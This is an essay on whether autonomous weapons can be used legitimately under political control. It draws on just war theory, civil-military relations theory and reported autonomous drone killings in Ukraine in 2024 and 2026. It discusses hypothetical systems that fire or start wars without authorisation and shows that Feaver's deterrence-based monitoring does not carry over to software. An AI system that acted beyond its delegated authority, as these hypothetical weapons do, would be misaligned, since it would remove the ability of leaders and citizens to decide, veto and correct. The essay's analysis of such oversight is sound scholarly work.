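# Political control of military autonomy as a condition of legitimate force

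## The principle and the terms it rests on

Political control of military autonomy is the idea that a state may rightfully use armed force through autonomous systems only if political leaders authorise that use, keep it within limits and leave people in place who can answer for it. Military autonomy means the performance by machines of military tasks, including targeting, without step-by-step human direction. (Political scientists also use the phrase for the independence of armed forces from government, which is a different subject.) As a principle, the idea has three conditions:

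1. The authority to use force comes from political leaders, meaning the office-holders entitled to decide on force for a state, such as a president, a cabinet or a parliament.
2. Those leaders delegate the authority within limits and can take it back.
3. Identifiable people answer for the result.

No single author or treaty states the principle in this form. It is a reconstruction from several literatures that developed mostly separately. The requirement of political authority comes from just war theory, the ideas about delegation largely from research on civil–military relations, and the concern with answerability from the law of armed conflict and a newer philosophical debate about machines and blame. Someone can therefore accept one condition and reject another. For instance, they might hold that only answerability matters, and that it makes no difference whether a general or a minister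 set the limits.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for force to be legitimate. An elected cabinet could order a war of conquest, set careful limits on every weapon and defend the war in parliament, and the war would still be unjust. The principle also does not require a minister to approve each shot, since armies have never worked that way. Orders pass down a chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates, and reports pass back up it. Many of the limits reach soldiers as rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Leaders can also authorize someone in advance to act later without asking again, which is called predelegation. Using an autonomous weapon closely resembles predelegation, because someone decides beforehand what the weapon may attack and it then fires without further approval.

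The condition that people answer for the result uses two more terms, responsible control and oversight. Responsible control is control by identifiable people who can understand, limit and stop what a system does, and who answer for it. Oversight is supervision and review of those people by someone with the power to correct them. An officer who can shut a weapon down from a console has control, while a parliamentary committee that later questions the officer's superiors and can change their orders exercises oversight.

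### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition is based on function, so the weapon need not look like a robot or contain anything people would now call AI. Because the weapon selects its own targets, its operator may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in an explainer.

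Remotely operated drones fall outside the definition when a pilot picks the target and decides whether to fire. So does decision-support software, which detects, identifies or ranks possible targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. In an interview for UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, dismissed the "human in the loop" as an illusion, arguing that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, some decision-support systems are in practice autonomous weapons. But his objection concerns the quality of human control, and it is clearer to treat that separately from what the machine can do alone.

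Homing munitions are hard to classify. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons, described one in an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches a missile. After a certain distance, the missile's seeker switches on, detects a radar and flies into it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz classes such weapons as semi-autonomous, presumably because the pilot had a particular target in mind. A newer kind of munition can fly to an area and run camera images through a classifier until one matches, say, a Russian tank. This weapon counts as autonomous because the human chooses only the type of target and the software selects which one to hit.

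Others define these terms differently. The UN's disarmament office acknowledges that no commonly accepted definition of a lethal autonomous weapon exists, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, and the Geneva talks on regulating such weapons will now run into 2028. Horowitz objects to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows what people mean by it. News reports use it, generally for a weapon that had no link to an operator when its software selected a target.

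### Whose control, and what kind of legitimacy

Civilian control is the subordination of the armed forces to political leaders outside the military. It is democratic only where those leaders answer to citizens. The Soviet Communist Party kept a firm hold on the Red Army but faced no contested election, so the Soviet Union had civilian control that was not democratic. A civilian dictator can authorise a weapon, limit its use and punish officers who exceed their orders. Whether that satisfies the principle depends on whether its requirement that "people answer for the result" applies to the dictator too.

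Legitimacy also has two senses that are easily confused. A use of force has normative legitimacy if it is rightly authorised and justified, whatever people believe. It has perceived legitimacy if citizens, soldiers or other states believe it is rightful. The principle concerns normative legitimacy. A poll in which most people recoil from autonomous weapons is evidence about perceived legitimacy, but public opinion does not make the weapons right or wrong. Governments still have practical reasons to care about perception, since allies and recruits act on what they believe.

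People who favour political control often add that it makes states more restrained. A state shows strategic restraint when it chooses to use less force than it could in starting, widening or prolonging a conflict. Whether political control produces restraint is an empirical question, and a state could meet all three conditions without showing restraint.

### Deciding to fight and fighting

Just war theory, the long tradition of moral argument about when and how people may wage war, has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to fight. It requires that war have a just cause, be a last resort, not be likely to cause harm out of proportion to its aims, and be waged by someone entitled to wage it, a condition called legitimate authority. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct once the fighting has begun. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion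 to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. On the traditional view, the two judgments are independent, so soldiers repelling an invasion can commit crimes and the invaders can fight within the rules. Some recent philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, deny that people fighting for an unjust cause can kill permissibly, even if they follow those rules.

Authority has usually been treated as an *ad bellum* requirement. A sceptic can therefore argue that the requirement is fully met once a government has rightfully gone to war. On this view, an autonomous drone raises only *in bello* questions, chiefly whether it hits the right targets, and the principle adds nothing to the existing rules of war.

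There are two replies. The first is that a cabinet which authorises the defence of its territory has not authorised everything its forces might do, so its limits have to be passed down along with its authority. The second, which seems harder to reject, is that some autonomous systems can fire before anyone has decided to fight. If a crew leaves an air-defence system in automatic mode during a tense peacetime patrol and the software shoots down a foreign aircraft, that shot is a step towards war that the tradition allows only rulers to take. It then becomes urgent to settle both whether the shot was permissible and who was entitled to start a war.

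### A ship's gun and a group of drones

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Horowitz told Schneider that when more threats arrive than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The gun is an autonomous weapon while the algorithm runs. By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The Phalanx has provoked little of the alarm that surrounds "killer robots".

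In a test in 2024, a Ukrainian unit reportedly launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the east of the country. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, they flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then entered what their maker called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," the maker said of the drone, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

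In both cases a person activated the weapon and software did the rest. The cases differ in how much people had decided before activation and how much they could still do afterwards. A Phalanx crew knows fairly well that the gun will shoot at fast objects closing on the ship, though one of these may be a friendly aircraft. The crew is on board and can switch the gun off. The people who launched the quadcopters had fixed an area and a time. If the maker's description is accurate, anything inside that area was a target, which could have included a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. Nobody could have called the drones back.

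The two cases also differ in what is known about authority. A naval gun operates under standing orders from a captain, who is also under orders. No published account of the drone test names the person who approved it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stage, yet the same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. If the prohibition already applied in 2024, either someone with authority made an exception or a unit went outside its orders. Whether the test met the condition that authority come from political leaders depends on which of these happened.

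### The killings reported in 2026

The evidence for the 2024 test is thin. *New Scientist* first reported the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who supplied the technology. He did not oversee the test, and there is no recording of the attacks, as HuffPost Greece noted. Piloted drones flew over the area later and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". From this the people involved concluded that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers. That may well be right, but the test took place during a counteroffensive, when other weapons could have done the same damage. Kyiv has not confirmed the account, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in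 Ukraine* (2026). Tom's Hardware called the interview the most compelling evidence yet of people killed at the sole discretion of an AI, but this overstates the strength of an uncorroborated statement by a manufacturer about his own product.

Kokhanovskyy described the test as a one-off, and ordinary practice in Ukraine looks different. In Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his unit's systems lock onto targets, track them and steer the last metres of the flight, but that the unit uses nothing that selects and strikes targets without an operator. This "last-mile" guidance spread because jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact.

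There is better evidence that an autonomous weapon caused the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station there. KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* initially reported one dead and at least ten wounded. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators believed no human had been steering the drone. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cited experts who considered these the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

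Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, gives the grounds for that belief. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands, and investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside them. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images it stored for navigation and code that they said showed which objects, including propane tanks, the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

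The code is the most important evidence here, because a missing antenna would not by itself prove that software selected the target. A drone can also fly a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out. Outsiders have not checked all the evidence. The *Times* reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in other attacks, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal strike, and the analysis of its code comes from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with such a system. In Rzeczpospolita's report, she said this would hold only if the findings were confirmed, but The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental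 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) omits that condition.

Even if every finding holds, human operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station, and on the Ukrainian account the software's part was to pick out a tank once it arrived. The drone never reached a tank because it hit a building next to the station and exploded. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," and doubts that a law built on individual intent can assign blame for such deaths. The difficulty is real, though perhaps smaller in this case than he suggests. Somebody sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, where people were likely to be standing, and would have had to justify that choice if a pilot had flown the drone the whole way. The published evidence does not show who that was, or how far up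 the Russian chain of command the permission came from.

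## Why authority over armed force belongs to political leaders

It matters who permitted the strike on Zaporizhzhia, and how senior they were, only if authority over force belongs in some particular place. The claim that it belongs with political leaders rests on a four-step argument:

1. War kills people, and exposes others to death, in the name of a political community.
2. Anyone who does this in a community's name needs authorisation from those entitled to represent it.
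3. Political leaders hold that title, and military officers do not.
4. So a system that can start or widen fighting without the leaders' authorisation acts without authority.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. When an army shells a neighbouring country and the neighbour shells back, some of the shells hit people who had no part in the decision to attack and may have opposed it. Critics have raised several objections to the rest of the argument.

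### A requirement older than the modern state

Parry (2015) points out in *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency* that Augustine and Aquinas considered authority the first and most important condition of a just war. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas required a sovereign's authority, a just cause and a right intention. He reasoned that private people had no right to declare war because they could take their grievances to a superior's court. In medieval Europe, kings, dukes, bishops and cities had overlapping powers, so it was unsettled which of them had no superior and could therefore make war.

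Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian, wrote in 1539 that a king who examines the causes of war by himself will make mistakes "to the detriment and ruin of the many". Wars should therefore rest on the opinion of the many, and of the wise and reliable. Estlund (2007), in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, notes that Vitoria does not choose between these two groups. Still, Vitoria tied authority partly to the quality of the decision, whereas Aquinas had tied it to rank.

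In modern textbooks, the requirement is usually that a recognised state, or something much like one, wage the war, and sometimes also that it decide to do so through its official procedures. According to Parry's 2015 article, such procedures may make decisions to go to war less rash, keep private interests from gaining too much influence and bring the decision closer to what citizens want. Even so, many writers treat the requirement as a bureaucratic extra, far less important than just cause.

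### What difference authority is supposed to make

Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, separates two claims about authority. Under the restrictive criterion, a war is permissible only if a body with authority wages it, so a war with a just cause and good prospects can still be wrong. Under the permissive criterion, those who kill on behalf of a body with authority are subject to looser moral rules than those who kill on their own account.

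The permissive criterion would explain why, on the traditional view, soldiers can fight rightly even for an unjust cause. Hardly anyone would say the same of bank robbers who shoot only armed guards. In the 2015 article, Parry imagines a criminal gang, the Zepos, that declares war on the state. Its gunmen identify themselves clearly, target only military personnel and use no more force than their goals require. Accused of murder, they answer that the injustice of their aims is a matter of *jus ad bellum*, and that they have followed every rule of *jus in bello*. The answer is absurd, and one reason, on this criterion, is that a gang is the wrong kind of body for its members to claim the special permissions of war.

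Only the people who switch on a machine can gain or lose permission to use force. Suppose a technician arms a patrol drone in peacetime on his own initiative and it kills four foreign soldiers. Under the restrictive criterion, any war he starts this way is wrong, whatever its cause. Under the permissive criterion, he also loses the usual defence that the dead were combatants, so he has to justify the four deaths as any civilian would.

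### Do people need permission to defend themselves?

The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre reject both criteria. They judge war by the rules that govern violence between private people, an approach Parry calls reductivism. On this view, there are two main ways to justify killing people who have not consented to it. They may be liable, meaning that they have lost their right not to be killed, for instance because they pose a serious and unjust threat. Or killing them may be the lesser evil, as when a raid that stops a genocide also kills some bystanders. A justified war is then a very large number of killings, each justified in one of these ways.

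Neither test requires authorisation. People may defend themselves and others without asking a government, so Fabre concludes that even disorganised groups and individuals "can have the right to go to war". The permissive criterion fails too, because a government's order cannot justify a killing that passes neither test. Reductivists do allow that being an organised state can matter indirectly, for example by improving the chance of success.

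Much of this is persuasive. A village fighting off a death squad does not need a minister's approval. But a target's liability to force shows only that the target has no complaint against it, and does not settle who may use it. In Parry's example, Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, and Vicky, who is competent to decide, refuses Rachel's help. It seems wrong for Rachel to use force anyway, although Angela is liable to it. If defenders need the consent of the people they defend, or at least the absence of a refusal, then a government needs authorisation from the people it fights for. Reductivists could accept this basis for the second step of the argument, because it comes from the morality of private self-defence.

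Consent is much harder to apply to millions of people, partly because it is unclear whose consent counts. Parry imagines the Welsh violently oppressing the Scots and France considering a rescue. If the whole United Kingdom voted, the English could block the rescue even if every Scot wanted it. Letting only the victims vote would ignore other people who might suffer from stray bombs or refugee flows, and the French taxpayers who would have to pay.

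A majority's power to refuse defence is also limited. In another of Parry's examples, kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group. Eight of them refuse rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, and two want it. Rescuing all ten seems clearly permissible, since the eight cannot refuse defence on behalf of the other two. But if one willing victim is enough to permit a rescue, the consent requirement becomes trivial.

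Parry replies that wars often defend things people hold collectively, such as territory and political independence, and that a collective decision seems appropriate for these. He adds that wars put their intended beneficiaries at serious risk, unlike the rescuer in the kidnapping case. He admits that the idea needs far more work. The point about risk seems the most relevant to autonomous weapons. A system that opens fire across a border may bring return fire onto the towns behind it. If the people there, or their representatives, had no say in whether the incident was worth fighting over, telling them that the target was liable does not answer their objection.

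### Why not the generals?

Even if someone must authorise war on the community's behalf, that does not show that this person should be a politician. Officers usually know more about war, and they may be better at telling an exercise from an invasion.

Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, makes an argument against rule by the wise that also applies to rule by generals. He accepts that some people are better than others at judging what to do, but reasonable people disagree widely about who they are. Catholics might choose the Pope and his advisers, while John Stuart Mill might choose the most educated. Estlund thinks a political justification must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and no claim about who is wisest passes that test. Elected leaders can claim authority without claiming to be wiser than anyone else.

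The same reasoning counts against giving authority over armed force to a machine, even a very accurate one. If a warning system were better than every cabinet in history at telling real attacks from false alarms, citizens could still reasonably disagree about whether a particular real attack was worth a war.

This argument has the awkward consequence that a great many governments also lack authority, because they are undemocratic. The conventional view of legitimate authority already excludes some of them. As *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) describes that view, failed states and evil dictatorships cannot wage just war, and neither can individuals or non-state groups. The consent-based view is less sweeping. Stalin had no democratic mandate in 1941, but most Soviet citizens probably wanted somebody to repel the German invasion, so his government could have had authority for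 that defence without having any to attack Finland in 1939. On either view, a dictator's lack of authority does not give authority to his officers or to the weapons they command.

### Obeying a fair procedure that got it wrong

Estlund's argument about soldiers begins with a jailer who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair, and the jurors made an honest effort. Estlund thinks the jailer should lock the man up anyway. For readers who disagree, he offers a milder case in which a court gives a man twenty years for embezzling $1,000, though any sentence over five years is indefensible. It still seems wrong for the jailer to let the prisoner escape after five.

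The jailer's duty comes from the trial, which was a fallible but real attempt to punish only the guilty. Estlund contrasts the trial with a vote on whom citizens would like to see in prison. Such a vote could be perfectly fair, with one ballot each, including the defendant, but it would give the jailer no reason to go along with the result, because nobody would have tried to find out who was guilty.

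According to Estlund, a soldier can have a duty to fight in an unjust war if the country made an honest mistake. The country's political process must include open and often adversarial debate, and must tend to produce only just wars, though it will sometimes fail. Soldiers have no duty to obey an order if it is not close to what justice would allow on the stated facts, or if the stated facts are themselves unreasonable. German soldiers under Hitler could not have relied on this defence, since they had no decent reason to think anyone was making sure the war was just.

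McMahan objects that some acts are too serious for any institution to make permissible, and that executing a person one knows to be innocent is one of them. Estlund (2025) returns to this worry in *The Weight of Authority in War* and concedes that his view is intuitively disturbing, because it implies that an order known to be mistaken could make a killing permissible. He argues that the stricter view, on which only considerations of death and injury can justify killing, is also counterintuitive. Under that view, a just country fighting for its sovereignty might have to spare some invading conscripts who are neither responsible for the war nor dangerous enough to count as threats. This does not refute McMahan, and Estlund does not claim that it does.

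This reasoning does not apply to a drone as it does to a soldier, because a drone has no conscience for a fair procedure to relieve. The officers who deploy it do have consciences, and if a cabinet, after a proper debate, orders them to arm the border, they may have a duty to comply even if they think the policy is mistaken. But the cabinet has only ordered them to deploy the drone and has not decided whether to kill a particular patrol on a particular night.

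The gap matters because Estlund (2025) defends obedience only in cases where the authority has considered whatever significant evidence the soldier has. A soldier who notices something new can sometimes report it or hold fire, but a drone's software may fire before anyone can look at what its sensors have picked up.

Another account of authority could extend to machines. Parry defends the permissive criterion using an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Roughly, one party has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first party's directives than by using their own judgement. This can hold even when some of the directives are wrong, as long as the mistakes are not obvious. Parry has governments and soldiers in mind, but the formula does not require the authority to be a person. If software could distinguish combatants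 from civilians more reliably than exhausted infantrymen, the infantrymen might have a duty to follow it. The software would then have a kind of authority over the soldiers using it, but no right to represent the citizens in whose name they fight.

### Who went to war?

Most autonomous weapons fire in a war that a government has already chosen to fight. Phillips distinguishes these from weapons already in place in peacetime, which select for themselves whom to fight, when and where. Only the peacetime weapons raise his problem about authority. Software that advises ministers does not raise it, at least formally. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought it inevitable that governments would use such software to help decide whether and when to fight.

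This narrows the argument to autonomous systems that could start a war or extend an existing one to a new opponent, for instance by sinking a neutral ship. People who oppose autonomous weapons in general will need a different argument.

Phillips thinks the problem is most likely to arise in conflicts with non-state groups. Such conflicts often have no clear front line, and the enemy may wear no uniform, so states increasingly identify targets one person at a time. Between 2004 and 2011, US forces in Afghanistan collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million people, equivalent to roughly one in six men of fighting age. When a conflict consists largely of separate attacks on individuals, it is hard to tell an attack within an existing war from the start of a new one, so software that selects the targets could easily start a new war.

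To test the principle, Phillips imagines such a system working perfectly. It monitors armed groups around the world, detects a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot stop, and sends machines that keep civilian casualties to a minimum. The government hears about the operation too late to change it. "Who went to war here?" he asks. If the government made no decision, it seems odd to say that the state went to war. It is also unclear whether the law of armed conflict applies, and so whether it protects the people caught up in the fighting.

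The natural reply is that the state went to war by authorising the system. Phillips notes that there is legal precedent for holding states responsible for bodies they empower to act for them. But he argues that defenders of these weapons cannot use this reply, because they present the machines as impartial enforcers of law rather than as instruments of a nation's political will. That doesn't seem to follow, because a parliament that sets up an impartial enforcer has still made a political choice, just as it does when it creates a court.

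His point about vetoes is stronger. Drawing on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, Phillips says that both the people in whose name a war is fought and the people it is supposed to benefit should be able to stop it. If Kuwaitis had objected to the Gulf War, that would have been good evidence that America was wrong to fight it on their behalf. Nobody can veto an operation that is over before they hear of it. However, this problem arises because Phillips's example allows no chance to intervene. A system that announced its target and waited an hour for objections would still attack without further human action, but it would preserve some chance of a veto.

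Phillips also considers dropping the authority requirement, since it may not matter who or what starts a war that meets every other condition. He finds it hard to imagine that a competent machine, free of human influence, would have started the Iraq War. Fabre reached a similar conclusion about authority with an argument that does not involve machines. But governments and citizens constantly disagree about whether a war meets the other conditions, and a veto gives them a chance to catch a mistake about just cause before anyone acts on it.

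### A drone on a border

*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot's software classifies the shots as an attack, and within a second both robots have fired on the soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or wounded.

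Suppose instead that two countries at peace share a disputed border, and only one government has approved armed drones that return fire to protect its guards. A soldier in the neighbour's patrol slips, his rifle goes off, and a drone kills five of the patrol. The neighbour shells the guard post, and by morning the two armies are fighting.

Fabre and McMahan can condemn the drone's shot without mentioning authority. The five soldiers were attacking nobody, so they were not liable to be killed, and killing them prevented no greater evil. A case in which the patrol really was attacking the post tests whether authority adds anything. Killing the soldiers might then be permissible by reductivist standards. But the government might have preferred to lose the post, protest and keep the peace, and its citizens might have agreed. The drone would have removed that option even though its software had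 classified the attack correctly.

A reductivist could correctly answer that the danger to citizens was already one of the harms to weigh before firing. But somebody still has to decide how much danger a border post is worth. Informed people could reasonably disagree about that, which is a reason to leave the choice to those who represent the people in danger.

A more practical objection is that a nervous human sentry could have started the same war. Armies let sentries return fire without asking the government first, and few people think this takes authority away from the cabinet. It is not obvious why a drone with the same permission should be different.

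A government can respond differently to a sentry's mistake than to a drone's. If a sentry panics, ministers can say that he misapplied his orders and put him on trial. If the drone worked as designed, the mistake lies in a rule that ministers approved, and other drones along the border may be following it too. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a policy report compiled by Erskine (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. If this conjecture is right, the drone's mistake is more likely to lead to war than the sentry's.

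The objection still has some force, because whether the drone's shot was authorised depends, like the sentry's, on what the cabinet approved beforehand. If ministers understood that a false alarm could start a war and approved return fire anyway, the shot was a mistake made under their authority, and they should answer for the policy. If they approved surveillance drones and a general added the guns, nobody entitled to accept that risk had done so. The case is less clear if ministers approved a package to protect border guards and nobody told them it could start a war. Deeks (2024), in *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, argues that using autonomy to initiate force may in effect delegate the decision to go to war. In her brief in Erskine's report, she recommends pressing senior leaders for clear instructions on whether domestic law permits such delegation and by what standards.

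The state would probably still be responsible under international law even though no person chose the shot. According to the same brief, the law is still developing, but an error like this would likely be a wrongful act by the state unless the mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or another circumstance precluded wrongfulness under the law.

People did make some of the decisions that led to this war, though. People on the neighbour's side chose to shell the post, and people on the other side chose to shoot back. After the first five deaths, the drone's government could still have apologised, published the recordings and offered compensation, although it would have had to act quickly and deal with an angry neighbour.

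On Estlund's account, whether the soldiers called up that morning have a duty to fight depends partly on how the government decides to go to war. If ministers learn from the recordings that the shot was an accident and then tell the country it was an invasion, soldiers who know this have no duty to obey. If ministers debate honestly and choose to fight because shells are falling on their towns, the soldiers may have a duty to fight. If ministers decide nothing while both sides keep firing, the soldiers are fighting without a political decision behind them, much as a jailer might hold a prisoner who has never had a trial.

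## Civilian control as delegation, to officers and to machines

Ministers cannot supervise every use of force, so they have to leave most decisions about it to people who know more about fighting than they do and who may want something different. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asked how a country can have armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what civilians have authorised. The same problem arises when a general adds guns to drones that ministers approved only for surveillance.

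Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes democratic control as a series of nested delegations, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates some of it to the armed forces. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon makes a further delegation, to a machine. Theories of the earlier delegations give some idea of what could go wrong with this one, although they were developed with officers in mind.

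### What soldiers may decide for themselves

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832, argued that war is a continuation of policy by other means. A war has no purpose apart from its political one, so the people who set the policy should also direct the war. But he did not want them to direct all of it, and wrote that political considerations do not determine where an army posts its guards or sends its patrols. That was reasonable when a single patrol could seldom change the course of events. An armed drone on a disputed border does a guard's job, but the rule for when it fires could start a war.

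The American political scientist Samuel Huntington tried to define the boundary between political and military matters in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called subjective control, some civilian group, such as a party or a social class, keeps the army obedient by extending its own power over it. Because civilians disagree among themselves, one group gains control at the expense of the others. Huntington preferred objective control, a bargain with a professional officer corps. Civilians make the basic decisions about foreign and military policy, officers stay out of politics, and in return civilians leave them alone within their area of expertise. He thought this would keep an army politically weak and militarily strong.

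Deane-Peter Baker, in *Agency Theory*, points out that Huntington's argument risks being circular. Professionalism is supposed to explain why officers obey, but for Huntington, part of being a professional officer is standing ready to obey. The argument is not circular if officers obey in exchange for autonomy, but then an incentive explains much of their obedience. The historian Richard Kohn worried that civilians who leave the military alone lose control over military affairs. Huntington thought the United States needed to become more conservative to survive the Cold War, but Feaver later replied that the country had instead become more liberal. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver also found that by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control.

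Eliot Cohen rejects the fixed line altogether in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. He calls Huntington's theory the "normal" one, but *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2013) notes his observation that governments have often violated it. Cohen proposes an "unequal dialogue" in which leaders and generals argue bluntly and often, and leaders may ask about any detail and have the last word.

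Cohen's view suits autonomous weapons better than Huntington's, because a sensor setting that seems like a matter for experts could cause a war. But the dialogue Cohen calls for needs a partner who can object. A drone can't, so a minister has to have that dialogue beforehand, with the people who design and configure the weapon.

### Officers who shirk

Huntington relied mostly on officers' professional character, whereas Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) starts from their incentives. It adapts principal–agent theory, which economists use to study how an employer (the principal) can get an employee (the agent) to do a job without constant supervision. Officers "work" when they diligently pursue what civilians want, and "shirk" when they pursue something else, however energetically.

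The Ashbrook Center explains that shirking includes foot-dragging and damaging leaks to the press as well as open disobedience. Officers can also shirk when they give advice. A general who dislikes a mission may exaggerate how many troops it would take, much as a garage may recommend a repair that the car doesn't need. Feaver assumes that officers value honour, freedom from interference, and policies that give them overwhelming superiority in battle without needlessly risking their lives. None of these preferences is disreputable, but each can lead an officer to act differently from how the government wants.

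Feaver argues that shirking is wrong even when the officer has the better policy. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," he writes. His reason is that citizens decide through their representatives, even on questions where experts know more. A general may argue against a foolish war as hard as he likes, but should then carry out the order. Feaver's claim is about who decides, so it does not make a bad decision good or determine which orders a soldier should refuse. For Estlund, a soldier's duty to obey depends on an honest process for deciding on war. Feaver can mostly take such a process for granted because he is writing about the United States.

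In simplified form, an officer in Feaver's model departs from instructions when:

gain from departing > chance of detection × punishment

Suppose an officer would gain 2 units of whatever he values by ignoring an order, and would suffer a punishment of 10 units if civilians found out. If the chance of detection is 0.1, his expected punishment is 1, which is less than the gain, so he ignores the order. If the chance is 0.3, his expected punishment is 3 and he obeys. The gain and the expected punishment are equal at 0.2, so civilians need a detection chance above that to make him obey.

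Civilians can try to change any of these numbers. If they promote officers who agree with the policy, and the gain from ignoring it drops to 0.5, any detection chance above 0.05 is enough. They can also watch more closely, although monitoring takes resources and officers dislike it. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected that as commanders saw new monitoring technology take away their autonomy, they would engage in more tacit bargaining over how much the president committed to a crisis.

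Feaver's main addition to principal–agent theory is that punishment does not follow automatically from detection. If civilians punish only half the officers they catch, the detection chance in the example has to exceed 0.4. If they punish one in ten, even an officer who is certain to be caught faces an expected punishment of only 1, so no amount of monitoring will deter him. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examine two cases in which they see little doubt that insubordination occurred. Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but General Colin Powell kept his job after, by their account, scuttling Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

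### Replacing the officer with software

If the agent is the software in a border drone, neither side of the inequality applies, because the software gains nothing by ignoring its instructions and has no career to lose. Feaver did not build his model for this case, and the extension is only an illustration. Engineers may use numerical penalties to train the software, but these are part of making it and don't work like the threat of a court martial.

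Control of software depends on how well people specify what it should do, test whether it does so, detect errors in use and correct them. Most of Feaver's methods for controlling officers have a rough counterpart for software.

| Feaver's methods for officers | Rough counterpart for software |
|---|---|
| Limits on what civilians delegate, such as rules of engagement | Limits on area, time and type of target |
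| Incentives, such as less intrusive monitoring | None |
| Screening and selection | Testing before deployment |
| Outsiders who raise the alarm, such as journalists or a rival service | The same outsiders, if they can find out how the system behaved |
| Audits, inspections and hearings | Examination of records, and new tests after each update |
| Taking back delegated authority | Switching the system off or withdrawing it |
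| Punishment, from budget cuts to prison | None, though engineers can correct the software |

The loss of deterrence is serious because deterrence lets civilians prevent misconduct merely by being likely enough to discover it afterwards. In the example, a detection chance of 0.3 kept the officer obedient even if nobody was watching when he made his choice. The same chance does not prevent software errors. A drone that sometimes mistakes a harmless patrol for an attack will do so just as often whether or not anyone studies the recordings. If reviewers have an independent 0.3 chance of noticing each error, the chance that they miss five in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. To prevent the first error, someone has to find the fault in testing or stop the drone before it fires.

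Software has one advantage over officers. Once engineers have found a fault and a fix that works, they can install the fix on every drone, whereas a government that has disciplined one colonel must still monitor the others.

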